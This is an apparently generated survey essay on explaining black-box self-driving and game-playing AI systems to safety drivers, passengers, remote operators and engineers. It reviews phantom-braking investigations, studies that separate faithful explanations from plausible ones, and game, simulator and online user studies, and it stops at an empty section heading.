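# Explaining Black-Box Autonomous Systems to the People Who Use Them in Real Conditions

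## What has to be explained, to whom, and what counts as real use

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a self-driving car or a drone. Many of these machines now rely on neural networks, which engineers train on large amounts of data instead of writing out rules. Such a network is a black box because engineers can record its inputs and outputs, but a person cannot read the reasons in between. Research on explainable AI tries to supply those reasons in a form people can use. For cars and drones, most of that research has taken place in games, simulators and online surveys, so it is uncertain how much of it helps people who ride in or supervise the real machines.

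When a self-driving car brakes to a halt on a road that looks clear, the person inside can't tell whether the sensors picked up a hazard that a human eye missed or the software mistook a shadow for an object. In the first case, the person should leave the car alone. In the second, the car is now an obstacle to whoever is coming up behind.

Car owners already report a milder version of this, known as phantom braking. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into nearly 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, and its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports. Drivers complained of losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead,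 though no car came to a complete stop, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). Incidents fell after software updates, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the case closed. NHTSA judged the demonstrated hazard low but noted that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

The cause is harder to determine from figures like these. Complaints rose when Tesla switched from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, but they also rose after news of a phantom-braking recall that year, so publicity may explain some of the increase. An owner on the motorway wants to know why her car slowed at that particular spot, and she can't learn that from a count of complaints.

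### From the sensors to the brakes

Several parts of a self-driving car can each bring it to a stop. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the core work of driving into perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception uses camera images and laser or radar returns to work out what is around the car, where it is and how it is moving. Localisation works out the car's own position and heading, including whether it is inside its lane. Planning uses this information to choose a trajectory, the path the car will follow next. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

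Other layers can sit between the planner and the wheels. Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) built one, *Lab2Car*, at the self-driving company Motional. It converts a rough sketch of a path from any planner into a trajectory that is safe, comfortable and physically possible for the car. They used it to run both a machine-learned planner and a classical one on cars in Las Vegas. Emergency braking is another layer and can override the planner altogether.

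The stop on the clear road could have several causes, and the brake lights come on in all of them. Perception may have detected an object that was not there. Localisation may have placed the car in the wrong lane, so that a vehicle parked at the kerb appeared to block its way. The planner may have chosen badly even though perception and localisation were both right. Or the planner's path may have continued straight on, and the emergency brake cut it short.

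Engineers write the rules of a classical planner, so after an odd stop someone can look for the rule that caused it. A learned planner is instead trained on data, often recorded scenes paired with the path a human driver took in each. The planner is a function *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *x* is the scene and *θ* is the network's parameters, which may number in the millions. Training adjusts *θ* until the average gap between the path *f*(*x*; *θ*) and the recorded path is small. Nothing in this procedure makes any one parameter stand for "cyclist" or "right of way", so an engineer can print every value in *θ*, and every intermediate number for a given scene, without finding a reason that a person could check. Motional, which promotes its own explanation method, says drivers and engineers are left to guess what the network is calculating.

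With enough testing, the car might not need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, exempt two kinds of system from the need for explanation: those whose errors have no significant consequences, and those that people have studied and validated so well in real use that they trust the decisions, flaws included. They say aircraft collision avoidance systems need no explanation. For complex tasks, though, they argue that nobody can list every scenario in which the system may fail, and that an explanation is one way to make the gaps visible. A planner could one day qualify for the second exemption through a long enough record on the road, but a test vehicle has no such record, which is why it carries a safety driver.

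Research has covered the chain unevenly. Omeiza and colleagues tabulate 20 representative works on explanation. Only three deal with planning, and two of those come mainly from general robotics. Almost all the rest deal with perception. Twelve of the 20 rest on what the survey calls unvalidated guidelines, meaning the researchers relied on their own experience of what makes a good explanation and didn't test it in a user study. The table is five years old, but it shows how little the field then knew about the planner or the people affected by its choices.

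### Five people with the same question

The survey sorts the people who need explanations into end-users, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. They can be sorted more finely by what each person has to do next and how long they have to do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that time pressure and expertise help determine which explanation suits a task.

A safety driver is a trained person who sits at the wheel of a test vehicle and takes over when it drives unsafely. The owner of a car with a driver-assistance system has much the same duty without the training. Owners using Tesla's Full Self-Driving must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, as Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) explains in its report on nine crashes under federal review. In those crashes the software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other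 poor conditions, when the cameras were not picking out hazards. NHTSA had earlier concluded that the warnings in Autopilot, Tesla's older system, were in some circumstances insufficient for something that needs constant human supervision. What these owners lacked was notice that the machine could no longer make out the road, and they needed it before the car did anything odd. (The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley wrote up her own experience as an owner in this position.)

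A passenger has no responsibility for the driving and may have no means of intervening. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the vehicles lack a permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal and accelerator. The survey's list of stakeholders omits remote operators, who help vehicles from a distance. A remote operator typically joins after the car has stopped and can see the scene only through the vehicle's sensors. The test engineer is the last to examine what happened and has the most time to do it.

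Suppose steam from a manhole caused the stop. The perception system reported the steam as a solid object, so the planner reasonably stopped for it. The table gives each person an answer they could use. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| User | What they must do | Time | A useful answer to "why did it stop?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Take over or let the car continue | A second or two | "Object in lane", to compare with the view through the windscreen |
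| Supervising owner | The same, without training | Seconds, if attentive | An alert to take over; afterwards, a warning that steam can cause such stops |
| Passenger | Wait, call for help or get out | Minutes | The car detected something ahead; whether it will move again, and who is dealing with it |
| Remote operator | Approve a way round or send someone | Tens of seconds to minutes | Where the supposed object is, next to the camera picture, and which paths it blocks |
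| Test engineer | Find the fault and repair it | Hours to days | Which stage went wrong, on what sensor data, and whether the car still stops in a rerun without the false object |

Giving one user an explanation meant for another does harm. The engineer's trace would pull the safety driver's eyes off the road, and the engineer couldn't tell from "object in lane" how the system came to classify steam as an object. The engineer's rerun also addresses a different type of question, a "what if", and Omeiza and colleagues found that explanations of that type are rare in work on driving.

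Existing classifications of explanations do not fit the safety driver well. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) distinguishes explanations for training, interaction, debugging and validation. In its scheme, end-users get explanations of particular events while the system runs, and experts get theirs when it is not running. A safety driver needs expert knowledge in a hurry, unlike the users in the paper's smart-home examples, such as the owner of a dishwasher that will not start because of a rule they once set against using power at peak hours. The paper's account of when people want an explanation fits the safety driver better. In that account, the need grows as a behaviour becomes more complex, more costly or less frequent, so a driver would need an explanation for a stop on a clear road but not for one at a red light.

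### Convincing reasons and real ones

Everyone in the table acts on a mental model, a working idea of how the machine decides, which they use to predict what it will do. A good explanation corrects that model. Many studies measure trust instead, which is riskier because trust is only useful when it matches what the system can do. An explanation that makes people more comfortable with a bad planner makes things worse. Omeiza and colleagues warn that people who trust a system too much use it beyond its scope.

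A faithful explanation identifies what actually caused an action, while a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not it is faithful. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a case in which a plausible explanation was not faithful. On a private track, a Motional robotaxi consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it stopped because it had detected the cyclist. Explanations from CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network, a module that makes a trained planner choose its path through named concepts) suggested a different cause. The planner, as configured, could not detect the cyclist properly and had chosen a path that would have ended in a collision. The car stopped because its emergency braking activated at close range.

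This is a single case reported by the university's own news office, but it shows why people can believe a false explanation for so long. The driver expected the car to stop near the cyclist, and it did every time. More approaches like these would only have strengthened the driver's theory. It would have failed on an approach where the emergency brake came too late, when the driver most needed to be right.

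A post hoc explanation comes from something that took no part in making the decision, working beside it or after it. The survey describes a system in which one network outputs acceleration and changes of course, while a separate video-to-text model, trained on driving footage with handcrafted explanations, writes the explanations. Given footage of the robotaxi and the cyclist, such a model might well write that the car stopped for the cyclist, since a person watching would probably write the same. Omeiza and colleagues raise a related worry that most datasets contain video of the road but no record of the vehicle's internal state, so it is doubtful how faithful explanations built on them can be. Post hoc explanations can still be correct. For example, an engineer who reads in the log that the emergency brake fired may well have the right explanation. But such explanations need checking, because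 nothing about how they are produced ties them to the cause.

### What counts as real use

Roboticists and human-factors researchers use "naturalistic" differently. When Heim and colleagues write about the difficulty of deploying experimental planners in naturalistic settings, they mean a real car on real streets, regardless of who is in it. Human-factors researchers study how people work with machines, so they also consider the person. *Explainability in Automated Driving*, for example, draws on what it calls naturalistic field observations, which include video and field notes from instrumented vehicles and interviews after the drive. In keeping with that usage, a naturalistic setting here means the real machine in its real surroundings, with a person who has a task of their own and something at stake. This excludes studies in which volunteers click through driving clips at home, because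 they aren't using the machine and have nothing at stake.

Few studies meet that standard. Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation help to grade how far the others fall short.

*Functionally grounded* evaluation measures a formal property that is supposed to go with a good explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree, without involving people. It costs little, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for types of model that earlier experiments with people have shown to be understandable. *Human-grounded* evaluation tests real people on simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the output to be different (counterfactual simulation). Laypeople can take part, so samples are larger and costs lower. *Application-grounded*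 evaluation tests whether real users do the real task better, for instance whether they find more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such a study should compare the machine's explanations with those a human expert would give, which is a demanding baseline.

Their scheme leaves two gaps that matter for cars. First, application-grounded evaluation includes experts doing "a simpler or partial task", so a test with a safety driver on a closed track qualifies even though there is no traffic and less danger. This makes it a looser standard than the naturalistic one. Second, the levels grade how realistic a test is but don't establish whether the explanation is true. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer measures only plausibility. Forward simulation is better, but only if the real reason and the convincing one predict different behavior in some of the test scenes. In a quiz made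 up of slow approaches to cyclists, the safety driver would have answered every question correctly using a mistaken theory.

Most of the existing evidence is human-grounded. It comes mainly from the experiments in games and other toy domains, followed by the simulator and online driving studies. Application-grounded evidence comes mainly from the field studies of people with real machines. Tests of whether a stated reason is the real one are largely functionally grounded, as are measurements of how accurately a planner's concepts describe a scene. The road tests of the concept display are application-grounded in the partial-task sense, while the accompanying online study, in which non-experts predicted what the car would do, is human-grounded. Fault-finding is application-grounded only when engineers use the explanations to find faults in a system they have to repair.

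## Experiments in games and other toy domains

A toy domain is a small artificial world, such as a video game or a grid, that researchers use in place of the real task. Mistakes by the agent (a program that chooses its own moves) hurt nobody, sessions are cheap to run, and every participant can face exactly the same situation. Researchers can also look up what information the agent had and what value it gave each option, so they can check whether a participant's account of the agent is correct.

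Commercial games can be too complex for these experiments. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of 10²⁶ possible actions in StarCraft II, and earlier researchers had found that people watching such games notice different decisions. Anderson's team built a small strategy game so that all participants would judge the same decisions.

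Most explanation methods are never tested on people, even in a simple game. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases in the title or abstract that suggested a test on people. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, described one. That figure is probably too low, because the search missed any paper that tested people but didn't use one of the phrases in its title or abstract.

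In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found user studies in 11% of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model classified the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks across all their questions. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Either way, the share is small, and some of the studies are poor. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report the number of participants, and in many, participants were asked little more than whether they found the method explainable.

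### Understanding an agent and working with one

In the game that Anderson and colleagues built, the agent has to attack one of four objects on a map at each turn. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means it played thousands of games and adjusted itself to score more points. For each action *a* in a situation *s* it estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future score it expects, and it takes the action with the highest value. A single number contains no reason, so the researchers split the value into six parts, one for each kind of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or the loss of a town:

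*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*)

A separate network learns each part, and the screen shows the parts as bars. The bars are a limited explanation but a faithful one, because the agent adds up these same numbers to choose its move. The other explanation is a saliency map, a heat map that highlights the objects whose properties most affect the agent's estimates.

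The 124 participants had no training in AI. One group saw the bars, one the heat maps, one both and one neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. Afterwards they described how the agent made its choices.

People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The bars seem to have helped more than the heat maps, whose separate effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). No group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions, and the best group changed from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without any explanation were already right. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than chance. At three decisions,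 the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best.

So participants could give a better account of the agent without being better at saying what it would do next, and a safety driver mostly needs the prediction. A Pac-Man experiment in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found no benefit for prediction, with heat maps proving no more helpful than plain screenshots. (Whether such maps are true to the agent is a separate question, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, regard them as a tool for exploring an agent rather than explaining it.)

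Those participants only watched, but the people tested in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) also had work to do. Each person worked with a software teammate to build an 89-piece house in Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building with them. The teammate could fetch and craft materials but couldn't build. A small decision tree with four possible outcomes controlled the teammate, so the researchers could show its whole current policy on the screen. They compared showing the tree with showing a short status phrase that gave only the tree's current result, and with showing no explanation.

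In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each condition and answered questions every two minutes. Both explanations helped people understand the teammate's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict its next moves.

The researchers then had 30 people build the house with the teammate as fast as they could, and the tree no longer had an advantage. Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the screen showed both the teammate's policy and its guesses about what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already expected a cooperative teammate to behave sensibly, so reading about its behaviour distracted them more than it helped.

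The expert result is only a hypothesis to test on safety drivers, who are also experts busy with a demanding task. The groups were small, and the researchers divided the 30 participants into 17 experts and 13 novices only afterwards, based on their speed in a solo practice round. Even the "novices" had played at least 20 hours of Minecraft. Overall, participants rated the teammate with the tree as more intelligent and a better partner than the one with no explanation, even though the tree had made neither group faster.

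### Reasons added afterwards and reasons built in

The bars and the tree both show quantities or rules that the agent actually uses. A group around Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl at Georgia Tech instead worked on explanations that sound human. *Rationalization* (2017) introduced the idea with Frogger, the arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The aim was to explain each move as if a human had made it.

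In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) had 60 people play Frogger and say aloud why they made each move, with the game pausing for ten seconds after each one. This produced over 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons, which the researchers used to train a network that translates the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence. One version took only the squares around the frog as input, and the other took the whole board. For a step to the right, the first version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front, while the second's was that a more central position would leave more time to react.

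In a test with 128 people, the generated sentences scored well above reasons drawn at random from the players' recordings, but below the best human ones. Another 65 people compared the two versions. The whole-board version gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, while 15 favored the other version. People also preferred the whole-board version, by similar margins, for a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

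The experiments by Ehsan and colleagues measure well how plausible an explanation is, but they don't test whether it is true. The moves in the test videos came from human players, so there was no agent's reasoning to compare the explanations with. Ehsan and colleagues are open about this and define a rationale as a justification that need not reveal how the agent decided.

Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, asks when it is appropriate to layer one black box on top of another, and how wrong rationales affect trust. He also says that after a failure people need enough information to choose a remedy, for instance whether a sensor or an incomplete model was at fault. A network trained on players' remarks seems unlikely to supply that information, because the game has no sensors and players never had to explain a move by citing a faulty one.

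Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, took the opposite approach and made the agent decide through examples that a person can look at. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, starts from an agent that already plays well. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the steps. PW-Net keeps the agent's encoder, the part that condenses a situation *s* into a list of numbers *z*. A person picks one or more prototypes for each action, such as a frame from a racing game in which the car is turning left. For prototype *j* of action *i*, a small trained layer converts *z* into *z*ᵢⱼ, and the network compares that with the prototype *p*ᵢⱼ:

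sim(*z*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ) = log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)]

Here *d* is the distance between the two and *ε* is a small constant. If *ε* is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a distance of 1 scores about 0.7, and a very large distance scores close to zero. The output for action *i* is the weighted sum of its similarities, Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ sim(*z*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ). A person also sets the weights *W*ᵢⱼ. Training changes only the small layers, until the wrapped agent imitates the original.

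The explanation is then "this situation resembles that left turn". Because the resemblance produced the steering, the explanation is faithful in a way the Frogger sentences could not be. But the encoder and the small layers are still opaque, so a person learns which frame the situation resembles but not in what respect. The network might be matching the bend in the road or the colour of the grass.

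Kenny and colleagues report that wrapping agents in PW-Net did not make them play worse. They also report a user study in which PW-Net led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanation methods or an unexplained black box. When Borzillo and colleagues ran PW-Net themselves, it matched the original agent in a racing game (218.6 points against 218.4) and fell slightly behind in Pong (10.7 against 11.9).

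Choosing prototypes by hand takes work. Borzillo and colleagues had the network learn its own prototypes, and *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to select them automatically from recorded play. But people may not recognise an automatically chosen frame as an example of anything in particular.

CW-Net, which Kenny (2024) and eight co-authors introduced in a preprint, follows the same plan with named concepts in place of example scenes.

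### Whether quiz scores and ratings carry over

The Minecraft players preferred an explanation that did not speed them up, and the Frogger experiments collected only ratings and preferences. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used photographs of food to test how far such measures can mislead. A proxy task is an exercise, such as guessing a model's output, that stands in for the user's real task. In their proxy task, 183 people guessed whether a simulated AI would judge that a plate contained more than a certain share of fat. In a separate experiment, 102 people made this judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

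People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the proxy task, 62% preferred the AI that showed photographs, and 58% trusted it more. Among people making their own decisions, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the list, compared with 63% with the photographs. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, since people guessed the AI's answer equally well with both explanations.

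Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort is the cause. People who have to guess the AI's answer must study the explanation and prefer one that is easier to take in, whereas people making their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the advice. A list that looks demanding may then make the AI seem more competent. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention to the explanations, and eight preferred the photographs.

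Explanations raised overall accuracy to 74%, compared with 68% with advice alone and 46% with no AI. But the simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted all its advice without reading the explanations would have done about as well.

The participants were online workers who judged pictures of food for ten minutes with nothing at stake, so even the "actual" decision was a toy task compared with a road test. I don't think this weakens the warning. If preferences can reverse between two online exercises that use the same photographs, they can reverse again between an online exercise and a moving car, and we can't predict the direction from the food experiment.

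User studies in the wider literature also often disagree about trust, understanding and performance, mainly because their methods differ, according to a review cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) want researchers to measure what people do with an explanation, such as debugging an agent or working alongside it, instead of asking how well they feel they understand it.

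### What a game leaves out

A typical game experiment lacks several conditions present when a car drives on a public road: a competing task, time pressure, sensor error, many interacting modules, rare failures and physical risk. Adding any one of these could make a successful explanation harmful. Researchers have some direct evidence of this for competing tasks and time pressure, but only infer it for the other conditions.

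The Minecraft experiments show that a competing task can stop an explanation from helping. The tree was the best explanation for people who only watched, but it didn't help people who were building. The same could happen to a safety driver, who has to attend to the road.

The strategy game's results might also not hold under greater time pressure. Anderson and colleagues allowed 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each later one, but participants with both explanations still ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A driver with only a second or two to decide might do worse with both explanations than with one or none.

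Game experiments leave out sensor error because the agents usually receive the true state of the game, so a tank mentioned in the strategy game's explanations is really there. A car that reports "object in lane" may have detected only steam, and an explanation that helps a player follow an agent's reasoning could persuade a driver that a nonexistent object is real. The food experiment imitated this problem with a simulated AI that sometimes misrecognised ingredients, taking apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and listed the wrong ones next to the photograph. People still caught fewer of its errors with the list than with the example photographs, which is discouraging for any display that relies on drivers to compare a label with the view through the windscreen.

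A game agent is also usually a single module whose output is the move itself. In a car, the emergency brake can override the planner, as it did when the Motional robotaxi approached the cyclist. A driver who knew from a faithful explanation that the planner had missed the cyclist might well predict a collision, which would count as a wrong answer on a prediction quiz. Drivers given the faithful explanation would then score lower than drivers given none, even though the explanation had left them better prepared to brake.

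Failures can also be much rarer in real use than in these experiments. The simulated food AI was wrong on six of 24 plates, often enough to keep people checking. A planner that fails once in several weeks gives its driver a long run of correct explanations, and the driver may stop reading them. Explanations that helped people catch frequent errors could therefore make them complacent about rare ones.

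An experiment without physical risk can count all mistakes equally. On the road, failing to prevent a collision is much worse than taking over needlessly, so an explanation could raise a driver's average accuracy and still make the car more dangerous. Risk may also change how people read explanations. Someone who could be hurt might study one that an online worker would skip, or might grab the wheel without reading the explanation at all. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people take mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis, so high stakes don't guarantee careful reading.

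### What a road test cannot show

The best argument for games is that researchers can check whether a participant has diagnosed an agent's fault correctly. In the strategy-game study, only eight of the 124 participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, pointed out that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues could confirm this by inspecting the agent's values, and they traced the cause to its learning method. During training, the agent sometimes made random moves that hit friendly units. The method counted such future accidents in the value of every move, and the agent still expected the penalties after the random moves had stopped. Nobody has a comparable way to check a safety driver's report that a planner seems afraid of parked vans.

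Researchers can also control games more tightly than traffic. All 124 people faced the same 14 decisions, and the groups differed only in which explanations they saw, so the researchers could separate the effect of the bars from that of the heat maps. Buçinca and colleagues placed the AI's errors at the same six points for everyone, which no company could responsibly do with planner failures on a public road. They then repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

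If an explanation doesn't help people in a game, where they have minutes to read it, exact data and nothing else to do, there is little reason to expect it to help in a car. This holds only for decisions where people needed help. At the four easy decisions in the strategy game, most people without explanations were right, so the explanations had little room to improve the results. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* similarly suggests that heat maps for Pac-Man might do better on moves that people can't predict from a screenshot. The useful test cases are the ones that people get wrong without an explanation, and in a game researchers can find those in advance and build the experiment around them.

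## Driving simulator and online studies

Some studies of automated driving don't use an automated car. Participants instead ride in a virtual car, watch video clips or look at pictures of traffic in an online survey. Most adults can drive, so participants already know roughly what a sensible car would do at a junction, whereas they would have to learn an invented strategy game from scratch. But the "automated car" is often a scripted animation or footage of a human driver. There is then no planner to check an explanation against, so the explanation counts as correct if it fits the scene.

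### What the car did, why, and what if

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) compared three kinds of message in simulated semi-autonomous driving, where the car sometimes acts by itself but a person is still the driver. The messages described what the car was doing, gave the reason, or did both. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim et al., 2024), which reviews the experiment, reports that drivers were safer with both kinds of information but preferred the reason alone.

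So the best content for an explanation depends on whether researchers measure driving or preference. Similarly, people in the food experiment preferred the explanation that helped them catch fewer errors. One possible reason is that a driver who shares the controls has to fit her own steering around the car's braking. If the message is only "Obstacle ahead", she has to work out what the car will do. A robotaxi passenger doesn't have to coordinate with the car, so the safety result may not apply to her.

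People also tend to explain a car's behavior by what it is trying to achieve. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above, such as one where a blue car brakes sharply as a ball rolls into the road and a child follows it. For each scene, participants described the blue car's actions, then explained why it chose them to reach its goal (a purpose), what influenced it (a cause), and what changes to the scene would make it act differently (a "what if"). Another 382 people rated 986 of the explanations but none of the descriptions.

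Raters scored answers that gave a purpose or a cause significantly higher than "what if" answers, though the differences were small. The best predictor of a high rating was how strongly an answer seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions, whichever question had prompted it. Even when asked only to describe the car's actions, writers mentioned a purpose in 38% of their answers. Telling writers that the car drove itself made no difference to the ratings.

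These ratings measure how plausible an explanation is. The writers saw only the animation, and the raters who judged their guesses about purpose knew no more than they did. "It stopped to avoid the cyclist" would probably have scored well as an explanation of the Motional robotaxi's behavior, but it was false. If people infer purposes this readily, a display that describes the car's purposes will often match what they already assumed.

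The low ratings for "what ifs" conflict with earlier research. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which an algorithm judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants found "what ifs" more satisfying than causes, and similar work found that "what ifs" also helped people predict a system's behaviour.

The difference probably comes from the task. The alcohol algorithm applies a simple rule, so a single statement such as "with three units, this person would be under the limit" reveals much of it, whereas one "what if" reveals little about a traffic scene in which many things could change. The wording of the question also matters, because it asked for changes to the scene and allowed answers in which the car then acted badly. One participant wrote that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians. Nobody in the driving experiment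 had to predict anything, so the result doesn't count against "what ifs" for a test engineer looking for a fault.

### What passengers ask

Participants can also ask the car questions instead of rating explanations. Wiegand and colleagues (2020) had already studied reactions to unexpected driving in *I'd like an Explanation for That!*, and Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, collected the questions people asked. Seventeen people watched six 30-second clips in a lab, two showing crashes and two showing near-crashes, and typed questions to the car after each clip. A hidden member of the research team typed the car's replies, a method known as Wizard of Oz.

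The participants asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups:

| What people wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To repair trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | Was anyone hurt? |
| To learn what such cars can do and how they work | 23.3% | How often can you detect road signs? |
| To check a guess about what happened | 18.5% | Did the rain affect your braking? |
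| To challenge a decision | 18.5% | Why did you advance with a car in front of us? |
| To know the car's situation and condition | 15.5% | Are your sensors working? |

Many of these questions have little to do with the planner's reasons. A passenger who has just been in a crash wants to know about injuries, damage and what happens next, which even a perfect account of the planner would not tell her. People rarely asked "what if" questions, which is consistent with the ratings in the animation experiment. They also asked about the car as a whole, although an answer might have to combine information from perception, planning and control.

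In a second experiment, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answering people's questions helps. They divided 83 people into four groups and showed them all six clips of crashes and near-crashes. One group saw only the clips. Another also read a fixed text about what had happened, a third could ask a language model questions, and the fourth had both the text and the model. After each clip, participants took a multiple-choice quiz about the event.

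The median score was 57 with the clips alone, 58 with questions and answers, and 65 with the text, whether or not viewers could also ask questions. Being able to ask questions made no significant difference to understanding, with or without the text. About 95% of the model's answers about the events were accurate, so wrong answers don't explain this result. But only 42% of the questions in the question-and-answer group were about the event. People can't easily ask about something they don't know they missed. For example, the clips showed only the view ahead, so a viewer might not suspect that a car was close behind.

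The text's advantage may be partly an artefact, because the researchers adapted the text from experts' notes on each clip and took the quiz answers from the same experts' annotations. One text even mentioned that the airbag had not deployed. A careful reader could therefore score well by remembering the text, without understanding the driving any better.

Participants took a separate quiz on how automated cars work in general. The group with both the text and the question-and-answer system had a median score of 68, compared with 64 for the other groups, but the difference was only marginally significant. When this group asked questions unrelated to the event, the model answered accurately 48% of the time. The researchers used a version of GPT-3 in 2023. A current model would probably be more accurate, but that would not change what people thought to ask.

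### Before, during or after the manoeuvre

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) gave 20 people an online questionnaire about five driving scenes, then asked whether, as passengers, they would like an explanation before or after a manoeuvre. All 20 chose before. The paper cites a 2018 experiment by Haspiel and colleagues that found the same preference among drivers.

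The questionnaire offered only two options, and its participants had experienced neither. The car can also only explain an action early if it has decided on it early. That is possible for a planned lane change, but when a child runs into the road, the car may brake before it could finish explaining why.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested when a self-driving car should announce events to passengers who may be busy with something else. Its 41 participants sat in the passenger seat of a virtual car, wearing a headset that let them see their own phone. At different times they watched the road, did a counting task on the phone with regular breaks, or watched a video on it. Each participant rode under two policies. Under the first, the car announced every event as soon as it began. Under the second, it announced an emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds to report a later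 arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and stayed silent about a pedestrian crossing, roadworks and a mild slowdown.

Participants rated the selective policy as much less interrupting (2.1 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and somewhat more appropriate (5.1 against 4.5). Both delayed messages scored about a point higher for appropriateness than the same messages given at once, and participants rated them about equally useful.

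This doesn't contradict the 20 people who wanted explanations beforehand, because Hamid and colleagues never tested a message that came before the event. They also chose messages that stay useful after a delay. News of a later arrival still helps after 20 seconds, whereas "braking for a pedestrian" would be out of date. Unlike a passenger watching a video, a safety driver can't wait for an explanation.

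An explanation after the ride seems to add little for passengers who had one during it. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which windscreen displays and light strips showed where the car was about to go. These displays and lights improved the ride for participants, but further explanations in a phone app afterwards added no value. The experiment measured the experience of riding, so its findings don't apply to test engineers.

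The form of the message matters as well. Schneider and colleagues (2021) compared light, sound, text, vibration and pictures of detected objects in a virtual ride. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, participants preferred light or object pictures when the car acted ahead of time, and light or sound when it reacted to something. They disliked text, although fixed text had succeeded in the crash-clip experiment. In that experiment, people read the text after the clip had ended, with a quiz to follow, whereas during a ride they would have to read it instead of looking at the road.

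### How much is too much

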